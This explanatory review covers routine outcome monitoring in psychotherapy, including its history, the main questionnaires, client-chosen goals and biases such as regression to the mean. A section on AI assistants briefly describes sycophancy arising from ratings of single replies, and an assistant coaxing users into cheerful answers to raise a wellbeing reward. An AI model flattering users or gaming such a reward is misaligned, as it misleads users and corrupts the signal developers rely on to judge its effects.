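# Routine outcome monitoring in psychotherapy as a model for wellbeing feedback to AI

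## What routine outcome monitoring is and why it is proposed for AI

Routine outcome monitoring (ROM) is the repeated use of questionnaires during psychotherapy to track whether a client is improving. The client answers a short, fixed set of questions before each session or at regular intervals, and the therapist sees the scores. If the scores worsen, they can change the treatment together. England's public talking-therapy service requires ROM at every session. ROM has drawn interest as a model for AI assistants because they also talk with the same people week after week, but the ratings used to train them mostly concern single replies.

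The practice has several names, which McAleavey, de Jong and colleagues (2024) treat as one family in *Routine outcome monitoring and clinical feedback in psychotherapy*. "Measurement-based care" is common in psychiatry and US health policy, and emphasizes using scores to guide treatment decisions. "Feedback-informed treatment" usually means a version in which therapist and client discuss very short ratings at each session. Barkham, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Routine Outcome Monitoring*, find the same three steps under all the names: collecting data from the client, feeding them back, and adapting the therapy when the data indicate a need. The last step matters most because questionnaires alone do not improve therapy.

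### One client's course of therapy

Barkham and colleagues illustrate the steps with Samira, a real client whose name and some details they changed. She was 22 and came to therapy with post-traumatic stress disorder after an armed attack in her home. She had also begun to clean compulsively. Before each session she filled in the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale, on an electronic form. Her therapist introduced it as a sort of thermometer, explaining that anxiety goes up and down and that the scores would help them see what made it worse and whether the therapy was working.

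Software compared each score with an expected-treatment-response curve, the course predicted for a client from earlier clients who started in a similar state. A limit runs above the curve. Samira's anxiety eased a little in the first few sessions, but at session 5 her score rose well past the limit, and the therapist received an alert that she was "not on track".

The alert did not include a reason, so the therapist showed Samira the chart and asked whether it fitted how she had been feeling, what else was going on, and whether anything in the therapy was not working for her. She talked about her debts and about quarrels with her boyfriend over the cleaning. Over the next few sessions, they concluded that the cleaning, and the time they spent discussing it, kept her away from the traumatic memories that the treatment had to reach. Between sessions 8 and 12, they phased in a plan for Samira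 to clean less and use the time to write and read an account of the attack, work through practical problems on a worksheet, and do relaxing things outside the house. Her scores then fell slowly. By session 16, they were returning to the expected range and she had started looking for a job. Therapy ended at session 20 with a GAD-7 score of 10. This was a reliable improvement, but 10 is also the conventional start of the scale's "moderate" band.

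The score's only contribution was to prompt a conversation at session 5 that might otherwise have happened later or not at all. One case isn't enough to tell which. Samira might have recovered on the old plan, and an attentive therapist might have noticed the setback without a chart.

### How well therapists spot clients who are getting worse

Researchers doubt that therapists usually notice when clients are doing badly. Lambert and Kleinstäuber (2019), in *Why Psychotherapists Should Measure and Monitor Client Treatment Response*, estimate that 5–10% of adults in clinical trials leave therapy worse off than they began, and report that only about a third of more than 6,000 clients in routine US practice improved or recovered. Therapists are much more optimistic. US private practitioners surveyed by Walfish and colleagues believed that 85% of their patients benefited. That figure should be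 discounted somewhat because, as Barkham and colleagues point out, only 26% of those approached replied, probably the more confident ones, and a British repeat of the survey found 65%.

The best-known direct test is reported in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan and colleagues, 2005). Lambert, a co-author, describes the design in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015). Forty therapists took part, half of them trainees and half licensed professionals with an average of ten years' postdoctoral experience. After every session for three weeks, they recorded whether they thought the client would end treatment worse off than at the start, and whether the client was already worse. They knew that they were competing with a statistical method, how the researchers would define deterioration, and that about 8% of clients were likely to deteriorate. They did not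 see the clients' questionnaire scores.

Of 550 clients, 40 ended treatment worse off. The therapists had predicted this outcome for three clients and were right about one, and a trainee made that prediction. The statistical method, which used the clients' questionnaire scores, identified 36 of the 40.

Accounts of the study differ on the details. Hannan and colleagues' abstract reports that the method had identified 85% of deteriorated clients by the third session and 100% by the end of treatment. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* (de Wilde Brand, Clarke and Arntz, 2022) reports that 36 of 492 clients deteriorated and that 86% of them could be predicted at session three. By any of these accounts, the method identified far more of these clients than the therapists did.

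It is less clear what the gap means, because these percentages count only hits. A rule that flagged every client would have caught all 40, so the percentages need to be read alongside the number of false alarms. Therapists trying to be right about each individual also had good reason never to predict failure, since predicting "no deterioration" every time would have been correct for 510 of the 550 clients. That reason does not apply to judging a client's present state. Lambert reports that therapists saw nearly 40% of clients as improved although those clients were reporting more symptoms than when they started.

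Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the questionnaire and its software, which makes evidence from other groups valuable. In *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) examined old files from a university counselling centre where clients filled in the same questionnaire but therapists received no systematic feedback from it. They found 70 sessions at which a client's score was clearly worse than at intake, and read the therapists' notes on those sessions. Fifteen of the notes recorded any deterioration, and 41 did not mention progress in either direction. The researchers then looked for easier cases, in which the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session, about twice the change that counts as reliable. Therapists noted a deterioration in 13 of the 41 such cases. Therapists can notice something without writing it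 down, so these figures probably understate what they knew, but they would have had to leave a great many observations unrecorded to account for all the deteriorations missing from the notes.

### How the practice developed

Therapists have had questionnaires for tracking patients since at least the mid-twentieth century, but few used them regularly. The modern practice dates from the 1990s. Until then, most research compared treatments by their average results across groups of patients. Howard and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluation of Psychotherapy*, proposed "patient-focused research", which follows one person's progress during treatment. Miller, Hubble and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond Measures and Monitoring*, credit them with first suggesting the use of session-by-session measures to improve therapy as well as evaluate it.

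Lambert's work began in 1992 with a practical problem rather than psychological theory, when a large managed-care company hired him as a consultant. The company wanted to measure its patients' outcomes and spend less on supervising individual cases. If scores could show which clients were not responding, its case managers could concentrate on those clients and leave the other clients' therapists alone. The work was therefore motivated from the start by concern for both failing clients and costs. The programme later drew typical recovery curves from the records of over 10,000 patients, as *Patient-focused research* (2001) recounts, and used them to identify "signal" cases, people who were progressing less than expected.

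The first trial of feedback itself was published the same year. In *The effects of providing therapists with feedback on patient progress during psychotherapy*, Lambert, Whipple and colleagues (2001) divided 609 patients into four groups, two with therapists who received feedback and two with therapists who did not. Among patients predicted to fail in treatment, those whose therapists received feedback stayed in treatment longer. Compared with those whose therapists did not, twice as many improved by the study's criteria and a third as many deteriorated. Patients who were doing well needed fewer sessions when their therapists received feedback, with no loss of benefit.

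Much of the later evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign people to groups by chance so that the groups should differ only in the treatment they get. Researchers usually express the result as an effect size (d or g), the difference between the groups in standard deviations. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 58 studies and found an effect of 0.15, smaller than early results had suggested.

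Scott Miller, a former student of Lambert's, and Barry Duncan heard complaints from clinicians and clients that Lambert's 45-item questionnaire took too long and that its print was too small. In a busy clinic, one late arrival could upset the day's schedule. *The Outcome Rating Scale* (Miller, Duncan and colleagues, 2003) replaced the questionnaire with four lines on a page for clients to mark. After a year, nearly nine in ten cases had scores at the agency that adopted the short scale, while use of the long questionnaire at another agency was 25%. This comparison somewhat overstates the short scale's advantage, because the first agency had made using it a policy and the second had not made the long questionnaire compulsory.

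### The main questionnaires

Six instruments recur in the research. They differ in length, coverage and scoring direction, so a rising score means improvement on some and deterioration on others.

| Instrument | What it covers | Items | Score range | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-45 (Outcome Questionnaire-45) | Distress, relationships, functioning at work, school or home | 45 | 0–180 | Worse |
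| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9) | Symptoms of depression | 9 | 0–27 | Worse |
| GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7) | Symptoms of anxiety | 7 | 0–21 | Worse |
| CORE-OM (Clinical Outcomes in Routine Evaluation – Outcome Measure) | Wellbeing, problems, functioning, risk of harm | 34 | 0–4 average, often multiplied by ten | Worse |
| Outcome Rating Scale (ORS) | Personal, family and social life, and life overall | 4 | 0–40 | Better |
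| Session Rating Scale (SRS) | The client's view of the session and the therapist | 4 | 0–40 | Better |

Hannan and Hatfield used Lambert's questionnaire, the OQ-45. Clients rate how often each statement applied over the past week, from "never" to "almost always". Most items are negative ("I feel blue"), and the nine positive ones ("I am a happy person") are scored in reverse. The questionnaire takes about five minutes. The average total was about 45 in a community sample and 81 among outpatients, and totals of 64 or higher are in the clinical range.

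The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 are narrower measures that track the symptoms of particular disorders over the past two weeks, with each item scored from 0 to 3. The PHQ-9 includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm, and the answer to it can matter more than the total score. The CORE-OM, a British general measure, also has items on risk. *A CORE Approach to Progress Monitoring and Feedback* presents the wider system it belongs to as a way to follow change at every level from the single session to the whole service.

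On the ORS the client marks each of four 10-centimetre lines, low to the left and high to the right, and the total is the sum of the marks' distances from the left end. Being so short makes the scale less reliable. Miller, Duncan and colleagues report that in a group of 86 people not in therapy, ORS totals correlated at 0.59 with OQ-45 totals, a moderate agreement. Scores from the first and second times people answered correlated at 0.66 on the ORS and 0.83 on the OQ-45. The four ORS answers also moved together so closely that the scale is best read as one global measure of distress.

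The SRS has the same format, but clients use it to report whether they felt heard, worked on what they wanted to work on, and found that the therapist's approach suited them. Together the two scales make up the Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS), the main rival to the OQ system. *Collecting Client Feedback* (Lambert and Shimokawa, 2011) describes how the two systems differ. In PCOMS, every client rates the therapeutic relationship, normally with the therapist in the room. In the OQ system, only clients who are not improving as expected answer questions about the relationship, as part of 40 further items that also cover their motivation, social support and recent life events.

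### From therapy to AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as models that predict text, and developers then tune them, in part, on human ratings. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two replies to the same message. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the assistant to produce replies with higher predicted ratings, which serve as the reward signal. Developers also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users, written principles, and tasks with checkable answers. Nearly all of this feedback concerns a reply or a finished task and comes soon after it, so it doesn't show how the user was doing a month later. The rater often had no part in the conversation, and users who rate a reply do so before they see its consequences. Raters can therefore prefer a reply that flatters someone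 into a bad decision, which is one source of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users beyond what the facts support.

A thumbs-up is much closer to the Session Rating Scale than to the Outcome Rating Scale. Clinics that use PCOMS collect both because a client can like the sessions and still be getting worse. Assistants receive plenty of session ratings but very few outcome ratings. Repeated wellbeing scores could fill that gap, but a developer might use them in three quite different ways.

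The most cautious use of wellbeing feedback is to evaluate a model. The developer would randomly assign users to one of two versions of an assistant, have both groups answer the same questionnaire over some weeks, and compare the average scores. Individual scores don't have to be precise, because random errors largely cancel out over many people, and the developer never needs to give the assistant the answers.

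Scores could also be used to adjust how an assistant behaves towards one user. This is the closest parallel to Samira's therapy, and a "wellbeing mode" for assistants would work this way. One person's scores would have to be good enough to act on, and somebody would have to decide what counts as off track and how to respond sensibly to an alert. Samira's therapist had a treatment plan to revise and a goal they had agreed on together, but an assistant that someone uses for spreadsheets and the occasional late-night conversation has neither by default.

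The most far-reaching use of the scores is to train a model on them. The questionnaire total, or a prediction of it, would become part of the reward signal, and training would strengthen whatever behaviour raised it, for everyone who later used the model. The average score would rise if users' lives improved, but also if the assistant coaxed users into cheerful answers or if unhappy users quietly dropped out of the sample. Psychotherapy has no exact counterpart, though clinics whose funding depends on their scores come fairly close.

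## Standard symptom scales or goals chosen by the client

On each of the six main questionnaires, every client answers the same questions, so a therapist can compare one person's score with a large body of earlier scores. Services commonly treat a PHQ-9 total of 10 as the threshold for likely depression. Researchers know roughly how much totals vary when a client's condition hasn't changed, and a clinic can average its clients' totals. All of this is much harder if each client answers different questions.

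The drawback of standard scales is that clients don't choose the questions. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of the Literature on Routine Outcome Measures* (Sorvisto, Charura and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these scales come from Western settings and that some clients doubt the scales are relevant to them. The alternative is an "idiographic" measure, in which clients write their own items and rate them repeatedly on a fixed scale.

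### What standard scales leave out

Researchers can find what a standard scale misses by asking clients what troubles them and checking whether the scale covers it. Sales, Neves and colleagues (2017), in *Capturing and missing the patient's story through outcome measures*, did this with 107 patients at psychiatric and addiction clinics in Portugal. Before treatment, the patients wrote down two problems and one thing that their problems made hard to do, then filled in the CORE-OM and the PHQ-9. Judges sorted the 279 answers into 51 themes and compared each theme with the items on the two scales. Among patients who scored in the clinical range, 95% had named at least one problem that the PHQ-9 doesn't cover, and 71% had named at least one missing from the CORE-OM. An earlier British study in primary care found 60% for the CORE-OM. Just over half of the themes concerned relationships (one patient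 wrote about "knowing that my mother is alone with my father at home"), and work was also a frequent topic.

The 95% figure is less damning than it looks, because the PHQ-9 lists nine symptoms of depression and the prospect of losing a job is not a symptom. The judges also knew what the researchers expected to find, although they counted a theme as missing only if it clearly had no counterpart. A bigger uncertainty is whether the missing problems change independently of depression. If a man's dread of losing his job eases whenever his depression does, a depression scale tracks it well enough without mentioning it. Sales and colleagues raise this possibility but did not follow patients over time to test it. There is some evidence of overlap in *Schema therapy versus treatment as usual for outpatients with difficult-to-treat depression*, a trial protocol that cites a correlation of 0.74 after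 treatment between the CORE-OM and the form that Sales's patients used. Even this strong correlation leaves almost half of the variation in one score unexplained by the other.

### How clients write and score their own items

Sales's study used PSYCHLOPS (Psychological Outcome Profiles), a one-page form. Clients rate from 0 to 5 how much they are affected by each of their two problems and by the thing they find hard to do. They also answer a fourth question, the same for everyone, about how they have felt in themselves over the past week. At later sessions they rate the original problems again. They can also add a new one, as patients did in *Evaluating the Impact of Eating Disorder Early Intervention on Young People's Work* (2025).

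The Personal Questionnaire takes longer to set up. It is a simplified version of a procedure that the psychologist M. B. Shapiro published in 1961, which proved cumbersome in practice. Elliott, Wagner and colleagues (2016) describe the simplified version in *Psychometrics of the Personal Questionnaire*. The client lists the problems they want help with, and an interviewer asks about any of five areas the client has left out: symptoms, mood, specific performance, relationships and self-esteem. Together they split compound statements and drop duplicates until about ten problems remain. The client ranks these by importance, then rates how much each has bothered them in the past week, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("maximum possible"). The score is the average rating. The interview takes about half an hour, but the ratings at each later session take less than a minute.

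Other measures are based on what the client wants to achieve. One is the Goal-Based Outcome (GBO) tool, which is common in English services for children and young people. Clients choose up to three goals, such as "wanting to feel more confident", and rate each from 0 (not met at all) to 10 (fully met).

Goal Attainment Scaling, which Kiresuk and Sherman published in 1968, is more elaborate because it requires a decision at the outset about what would count as success. Lloyd, Duncan and Cooper (2019), in *Idiographic Goal Measures for Psychotherapy*, review it alongside eight other goal measures. A trained professional, ideally working with the client, identifies at least three goals and picks an observable indicator for each. For "decrease hostility", the indicator might be the number of angry outbursts a week. They then write down the result they expect by the end of treatment, with two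 better and two worse results around it:

| Level | Meaning | Angry outbursts per week |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Much more than expected | None |
| +1 | Somewhat more than expected | 1–2 |
| 0 | Expected | 3–4 |
| −1 | Somewhat less than expected | 5–6 |
| −2 | Much less than expected | More than 6 |

After treatment someone, preferably an independent rater, records which level the client reached on each goal. A formula combines the levels into a T-score, on which 50 means that the client did as well as expected overall. If all goals have equal weight, it is

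T = 50 + 10 × (sum of the levels) ÷ √(0.7n + 0.3n²)

where n is the number of goals and 0.3 is the assumed average correlation between them. A client with three goals who ends at +1, +1 and 0 scores 50 + 20 ÷ √4.8, or about 59.

This number measures how the client did against expectations, not how well the client is. Someone who still has three outbursts a week gets a 0 on the scale above, but would have got +1 if the therapist had expected five. The method is also too slow to use at every session. Lloyd and colleagues cite about 20 minutes to set the goals, a similar time to score them and some 14 hours of staff training.

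Norse Feedback is a compromise between fixed and personal questions. McAleavey and colleagues describe a pool of 18–22 brief scales and an algorithm that selects among them based on the client's previous answers. One client may get more questions about sadness and another more about eating, so nobody has to complete every scale at every visit. Because the items within each scale are standard, clients who answer the same scale can still be compared. However, the system can only register concerns that fit one of its scales. The patient worried about her mother could report anxiety or sadness, but could not make the worry itself an item.

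### How well personal items measure change

Elliott and colleagues tested whether the Personal Questionnaire, whose items clients write themselves, is too erratic to measure anything. They used five samples from the United States, Scotland and Portugal, covering 7,107 sessions. Its internal consistency (how closely the items vary together) was 0.80 before therapy, above the usual minimum of 0.7, though clients typically had one or two items that did not follow the rest. Scores at intake and at the first session, an average of 34 days later, correlated at only 0.57, which could reflect error, real change or both.

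That instability makes it harder to tell whether one person has changed. Elliott and colleagues calculate that a client's average must move by 1.67 points, or 28% of the scale's range, before the change is reliable, meaning larger than measurement error would plausibly produce. The corresponding figure they quote for the CORE-OM is 0.59 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 15% of its range. So although the average improvement over therapy was very large, at 1.25 standard deviations, only 36% of clients passed the threshold for reliable improvement.

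Personal measures often show more change than standard ones. *Evaluation of NHS Practitioner Health* (2021) found that PSYCHLOPS scores improved more than scores on four other instruments at a mental health service for health professionals. The usual explanation is that a standard scale's total includes questions about problems the client never had, and answers to those can't improve. Another explanation is that clients write down whatever is worst when they start, and problems at their worst tend to ease with or without treatment. Before-and-after comparisons also leave out clients who stop filling in forms. *Measuring Psychological Change during Cognitive Behaviour Therapy in Primary Care* (2011) reports completion rates of 47% and 34% in two earlier PSYCHLOPS studies that relied on first and last sessions.

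A comparison with untreated people can separate these explanations. Duncan, Cooper and Saxon (2022), in *Test–retest stability, convergent validity, and sensitivity to change for the Goal‐Based Outcome*, examined GBO ratings from a trial in which 329 pupils at 18 London schools received the school's usual pastoral care, with or without counselling. Both groups set goals at the start, so any natural easing should have affected both. The goal ratings still picked up the effect of counselling better than a ten-item distress scale did, which is good evidence that the extra sensitivity is partly real. But the pupils knew whether they had received counselling, and may have rated their goals generously after weeks of working on them.

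### When the score and the goal disagree

Suppose a client, Daniel, starts therapy with a PHQ-9 score of 16. Since his divorce he has hardly seen his teenage daughter, and his goal is to have a regular place in her life again. Ten sessions later they have dinner every week, and he rates his progress toward the goal at 9, up from 1. His PHQ-9 score is 15, because he still sleeps badly and feels tired and low on most days. A therapist who saw only the PHQ-9 would conclude that the therapy isn't working and might abandon an approach that has given Daniel what he most wanted. A therapist who saw only the goal rating might end the therapy and leave a serious depression untreated. A therapist who saw both would probably continue the therapy and turn to his sleep and low mood.

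Ruth, also invented, starts with a PHQ-9 score of 17 and wants to go back to teaching. After ten sessions her score is 6, but she hasn't contacted the school and her goal rating has only risen from 1 to 2. By the symptom score she has recovered and could be discharged. The goal rating would lead the therapist to ask why she hasn't gone back. She may have changed her mind about teaching, or she may feel better because she is avoiding the classroom, in which case her depression could return when term starts. Moeller, Slade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond implementation barriers*, point out more generally that a standard score can improve while something the person values more gets worse.

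Daniel's pattern is much more common than Ruth's, at least among teenagers. Krause, Edbrooke-Childs and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Comparing Apples with Oranges?*, analysed the records of 572 adolescents treated for anxiety or depression in England. About 70% improved on their goals and 43% on symptoms. About 35% improved on goals but not symptoms, and 8% improved on symptoms but not goals. The criteria for improvement somewhat favoured goals, since a three-point rise on any one goal was enough if no other goal fell by as much.

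Standard scales can also give conflicting results. In a larger group of 1,401 adolescents who answered two symptom questionnaires, 49% improved reliably on one and 23% on the other, and the two results conflicted in 31% of cases. Results for goals and symptoms conflicted in 43%. A therapist who replaced the goal sheet with a second symptom scale would therefore still see many conflicting results.

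Progress on goals doesn't necessarily bring relief from distress. In a pilot trial with 68 pupils, Duncan, Saxon and colleagues (2026) assigned counsellors either to add goal setting or to work as usual (*The effectiveness of goal setting and monitoring in school‐based humanistic counselling*). In the goal-setting group, 62% of the pupils with final ratings improved reliably on their goals, but only 37% did so on the distress scale. Distress at the end was about the same in both groups, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from goal setting. Pupils who set goals missed fewer sessions, 1.7 on average against 3.2.

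### Objections to personal goals

The most obvious objection to client-chosen goals is that they can be too easy. Leaving the house once a week is hard for some clients but easy for others, and a therapist whose results are under scrutiny has a reason to suggest easy goals. Independent assessors can help. In the 2022 London study, pupils set their goals with an assessor instead of their counsellor, so the counsellor could not steer their choices. Independent monitors of Goal Attainment Scaling have judged about 85% of goals relevant, but a relevant goal can still be easy. Within therapy, an easy goal does little harm because the client can set a harder one next week. It becomes a problem when outsiders treat the goal rating as proof of success.

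Goals also change. A client who arrives wanting fewer arguments with her husband may decide to leave him, and her first goal then means little. Such changes may be less common than expected. In a study of only 12 clients that Lloyd and colleagues cite, about 76% of concerns appeared on lists made a month apart. Goals are awkward to revise in Goal Attainment Scaling because each new one needs five new levels. The Goals Form, a short sheet on which clients rate up to seven goals, allows additions and counts a reworded goal as a new one. This keeps the goals up to date, but totals from different sessions may then cover different goals. Fixed wording doesn't fully solve this problem, since clients may come to read the same question differently.

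The objection that personal goals can't rank services is the hardest to answer. Elliott and colleagues reply that each person's list has a common meaning, the most important problems they want to work on, and that standard items also mean different things to different people. That justifies averaging the scores in research, but it doesn't show that a rise from 3 to 7 in one clinic is equivalent to the same rise in another. NHS England already uses goal scores as a key metric for children's mental health services. Lloyd and colleagues consider the evidence insufficient for comparing services this way and recommend always pairing goals with a standard scale. Pairing them is also safer, because a client who is asked only about goals may never mention suicidal thoughts, which the PHQ-9 and CORE-OM both cover.

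### People without a diagnosis

Pairing works less well for people who have few symptoms to begin with. Someone who scores 3 on the PHQ-9 can improve by at most three points, however much better their life becomes. Because of this floor effect, Krause and colleagues left out adolescents with only mild problems. On the longer of their two symptom scales, a reliable improvement required a fall of almost 16 points, so anyone who started below that could not have achieved one. Most users of a general AI assistant probably also have few symptoms. A symptom scale could still show that some of them were getting worse, but it would be a poor measure of whether the assistant helped the others.

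Wellbeing scales have more room at the healthy end because they ask about good things. The WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, has five statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people to judge their lives as a whole, with statements such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". Both measure something different from symptoms. A person can sleep, eat and concentrate normally and still find life dull, and someone with recurring anxiety can be satisfied with how things have turned out. The two scales also cover different timeframes, so a good fortnight should raise a person's WHO-5 score but gives them little reason to change how they judge their life as a whole.

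Personal items don't require a disorder. In Elliott's Portuguese sample, 76% of clients had no formal diagnosis, and they rated about five problems each. But they had all come for therapy, so they wanted to change something about how they felt or lived. Outside therapy, a person's most important goal may have little to do with wellbeing. Someone who wants to finish a thesis can go from 2 to 10 on that goal while their WHO-5 score falls every month.

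## How repeated questioning changes the answers

When a client's PHQ-9 score falls from 16 to 11 over a few weeks of therapy, the therapy may not be the cause. The first score may come from an unusually bad week. People also tend to answer a questionnaire differently once they are familiar with it. Filling it in can make someone feel better or worse, and some clients choose their answers based on who will read them. A therapist or researcher can check for each of these effects, but each needs a different check.

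### Starting at the worst moment

Most people start therapy or download a mood tracker when they feel unusually bad. Because their first scores are extreme, their later scores will on average be closer to their usual level, whether or not anyone does anything to help. This is called regression to the mean.

Suppose 300 people each have a PHQ-9 score that averages 10 over the year. In any given week, 100 of them score 6, 100 score 10 and 100 score 14, at random. Each person turns on a weekly check-in, in an app or an AI assistant, the first time they reach 14, so everyone's first recorded score is 14. One week after starting, their scores again divide evenly between 6, 10 and 14, with an average of 10. The records show an average improvement of 4 points, and a third of the users seem to have improved by 8, although no one's long-run average has changed.

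Real moods carry over from one week to the next, which slows the fall. The expected later score is

usual level + r × (first score − usual level)

where r is the correlation between scores in the two weeks. If r is 0.5 after one week and halves with each further week, the average goes from 14 to 12, 11 and 10.5. On a chart, this looks just like a treatment that works quickly at first and then levels off. Some of the initial excess is real distress that passes and some is random measurement error, but both fade in the same way.

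*Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory* compared changes on the BDI-II, a 21-item depression questionnaire, with patients' own judgements of whether they had improved. Among patients who said they felt "the same", scores still fell by an average of 6.4 points in two trials and 4.4 in a third. Selection for all three trials favoured people with high scores at entry, so regression to the mean is a likely cause. In the trial with the smaller drop, 59% of patients had been depressed for more than two years, compared with under 15% in the others. This is also consistent with regression to the mean, since long-standing depression probably has fewer brief peaks, but patients may also have misremembered how they felt at the start.

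The simplest check is to measure more than once before treatment begins. If a client scores 16 when applying and 12 at the first session, the therapist can't have caused the fall, and 12 is the fairer starting point.

### Why first answers run high

Symptom scores often drop between the first and second questionnaire, even when people weren't selected for being in a bad week. In a large US survey, the psychiatric researcher Lee Robins noticed that people at second interviews often failed to report lifetime symptoms they had reported at the first, though a lifetime total can't shrink. Researchers called this pattern "attenuation", which implies that the later answers are too low.

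Shrout, Stadler and colleagues ran four experiments for *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports* (2018) and concluded that first answers are too high. In one, recent law graduates and their partners rated their moods every morning and evening for 44 days, beginning five weeks before the graduates' bar exam. The researchers randomly assigned other couples to first answer the same form two weeks before the exam, the day before it, or a week after it. People who answered on the same day were equally close to the exam, so any consistent difference between the groups had to come from having answered before.

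A week after the exam, when most of the graduates were on holiday, those answering for the first time reported much more morning anxiety than those who had kept the diary (d = 0.84). The first-time group was small, with at most 34 couples, and the graduates' anxiety showed no such gap on the day before the exam. But the diary-keepers' anxiety rose as the exam approached and fell afterwards, as real anxiety should, and the first answers were too high to fit this pattern. The diary-keepers themselves reported more morning anxiety on day 1 than on day 8 (d = 0.47), even though the exam was a week closer by day 8.

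The effect can seriously distort a result. In the second experiment, 246 students started their diaries on one of seven randomly chosen days before a science exam. Their physical symptoms fell by 0.18 standard deviations from the day before the exam to the day after it, while the initial elevation on the same measure was 0.34. A researcher who took the first measurement on the day before the exam would have found a drop of 0.52, almost three times as large.

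In the third experiment, students answered surveys every two months instead of every day, and the median effect was 0.16, smaller than the 0.26 and 0.34 in the first two. The effect on general distress was 0.29, which is just under two points on a scale with a standard deviation of 6. Across these three experiments, negative moods and physical symptoms were more affected than positive moods.

Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023) ran a larger replication with a simpler design, reported in *Bias in Self-Reports*. They recruited people online on a single day and randomly assigned them to start answering one or two days later. When both groups answered two days after recruitment, those answering for the first time reported anxiety 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who had started the day before, and general negative mood 0.26 higher. The two groups reported almost the same vigour.

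However, Anvari and colleagues cite a diary experiment with more than 1,200 women in Germany that found no initial elevation. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* analysed seven studies that questioned people several times a day and found little evidence of a consistent effect. The experiments with random start dates are convincing enough to make any first score suspect, but the findings conflict too much for anyone to correct that score by subtracting a fixed amount.

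The cause is also unsettled. People might really become less anxious once they know what the questionnaire involves. Shrout and colleagues tested this by having some students rate their roommates' distress, and those ratings also started high (d = 0.13). Anvari and colleagues reply that people judge others partly by how they feel themselves, so raters who have become calmer may rate their roommates as calmer too. In the fourth experiment, some students kept a diary for a supposedly unrelated health study before switching to the exam study. Their answers did not jump when the exam study began, which suggests that experience with the questions matters more than the sense of starting a new conversation with a researcher. Shrout and colleagues think the most promising explanation is that people use less extreme answers as they get to know a scale.

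It is unclear how long such drops last on clinical scales. In *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, participants' PHQ-9 scores fell while they were frequently reporting their emotions but were back at their original level a month later. Growing familiarity with the scale alone would not explain that rebound. A temporary lift from taking part could explain it, but the pattern was similar in all three groups, so comparing them can't show the cause.

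Researchers can detect initial elevation by randomly staggering start dates, as in these experiments. A clinic can ask clients to fill in the questionnaire once for practice and discard the result. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* found that first answers differ from those given a week later in their spread as well as their average, and discarding the first answers helps with both problems.

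### Careless answers and changing standards

After many sessions, some clients stop reading the questions. On the PHQ-9, ticking the first column all the way down gives a total of 0, which looks like full recovery. The OQ-45 has nine reversed items, so answering "never" to everything gives 36 points. That is better than the community average, but the answers contradict each other, because the client reports never feeling blue and never being happy. Reversed items can therefore expose careless answering, as can very short completion times. Anvari and colleagues excluded anyone who gave the same rating to every item. A clinic should be more careful about discarding such forms, since a client who has lost interest in the questionnaire may also have lost interest in the therapy.

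Attentive clients can change what they mean by an answer, which is called response shift. Truijens, Van Nieuwenhove and colleagues describe three forms of it in *How questionnaires shape experienced symptoms* (2021). In recalibration, the client's standard for rating a symptom changes. After a calm month, for example, she may realise that the anxiety she had rated 5 out of 7 was really a 7. In reprioritization, a symptom stays the same but matters less to her. In reconceptualization, she comes to understand a symptom differently, perhaps seeing her crying as grief rather than illness.

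Response shift can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. If the client above now rates her anxiety at 5 by her new standard, her score hasn't changed even though she has improved. One check is to ask clients at the end of therapy to rate again how they were at the beginning. A large gap between the two ratings suggests that their standard has changed. But this check relies on memory, and people who believe that therapy worked may remember starting out worse than they did.

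A score can also stay the same because the form doesn't measure what changed. Ching, Dewar-Haggart and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring depression with the PHQ-9 in primary care*, interviewed a patient whose symptoms came as often as before but had become less intense. The PHQ-9 measures only how often symptoms occur, so the patient couldn't report the improvement on it.

### When being asked changes how people feel

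Besides affecting how people translate feelings into numbers, the questions can change the feelings themselves, which researchers call reactivity. Truijens and colleagues followed Amy and June, two 26-year-old women who took part in psychotherapy research in Ghent. Both were terrified that they were going mad and regularly filled in a set of questionnaires.

Amy had had suicidal thoughts all her life and took them as proof that she was mad. One questionnaire offered four answers on suicide, from having no such thoughts to intending to act on them given the chance, and she always chose the second. Seeing the worse options helped her recognise that her own thoughts were fairly mild and that other people had them too. She also learned to tell a bad week from a permanent state by answering questions about the past week.

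June reacted in the opposite way. She was not suicidal, but the suicide items frightened her, and she wrote beside one of them, "scares me, want it to go away!!!" An item about urges to hurt other people scared her so much that she expected to be "focused on that all week". The researchers consider June an extreme case and Amy fairly typical.

Other patients describe milder versions of both reactions. For *How patients and clinicians experience the utility of a personalized clinical feedback*, Hovland, Ytrehus and colleagues (2020) interviewed 12 patients and 22 clinicians at a Norwegian service that had introduced Norse Feedback. A patient they call Anna said the questions made her think through how her week had really been, where before there had been only "chaos". She was also upset when a statement about feeling worthless came just before a question on suicide. Seeing the results matters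 too. One patient in Ching's study felt relieved when her score went down, because it meant getting help was worth it.

If some people feel better for being asked and others feel worse, the average effect could be close to zero. Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions*, combined eight randomised trials with 1,230 participants who had depression or bipolar disorder. Participants in the monitoring groups tracked their moods at least weekly for three months or more. The review found no robust effect in either direction:

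| Symptoms measured | Comparisons | Effect size (negative = fewer symptoms) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mania in bipolar disorder | 6 | −0.16 | −0.34 to 0.01 |
| Depression in bipolar disorder | 6 | −0.08 | −0.31 to 0.15 |
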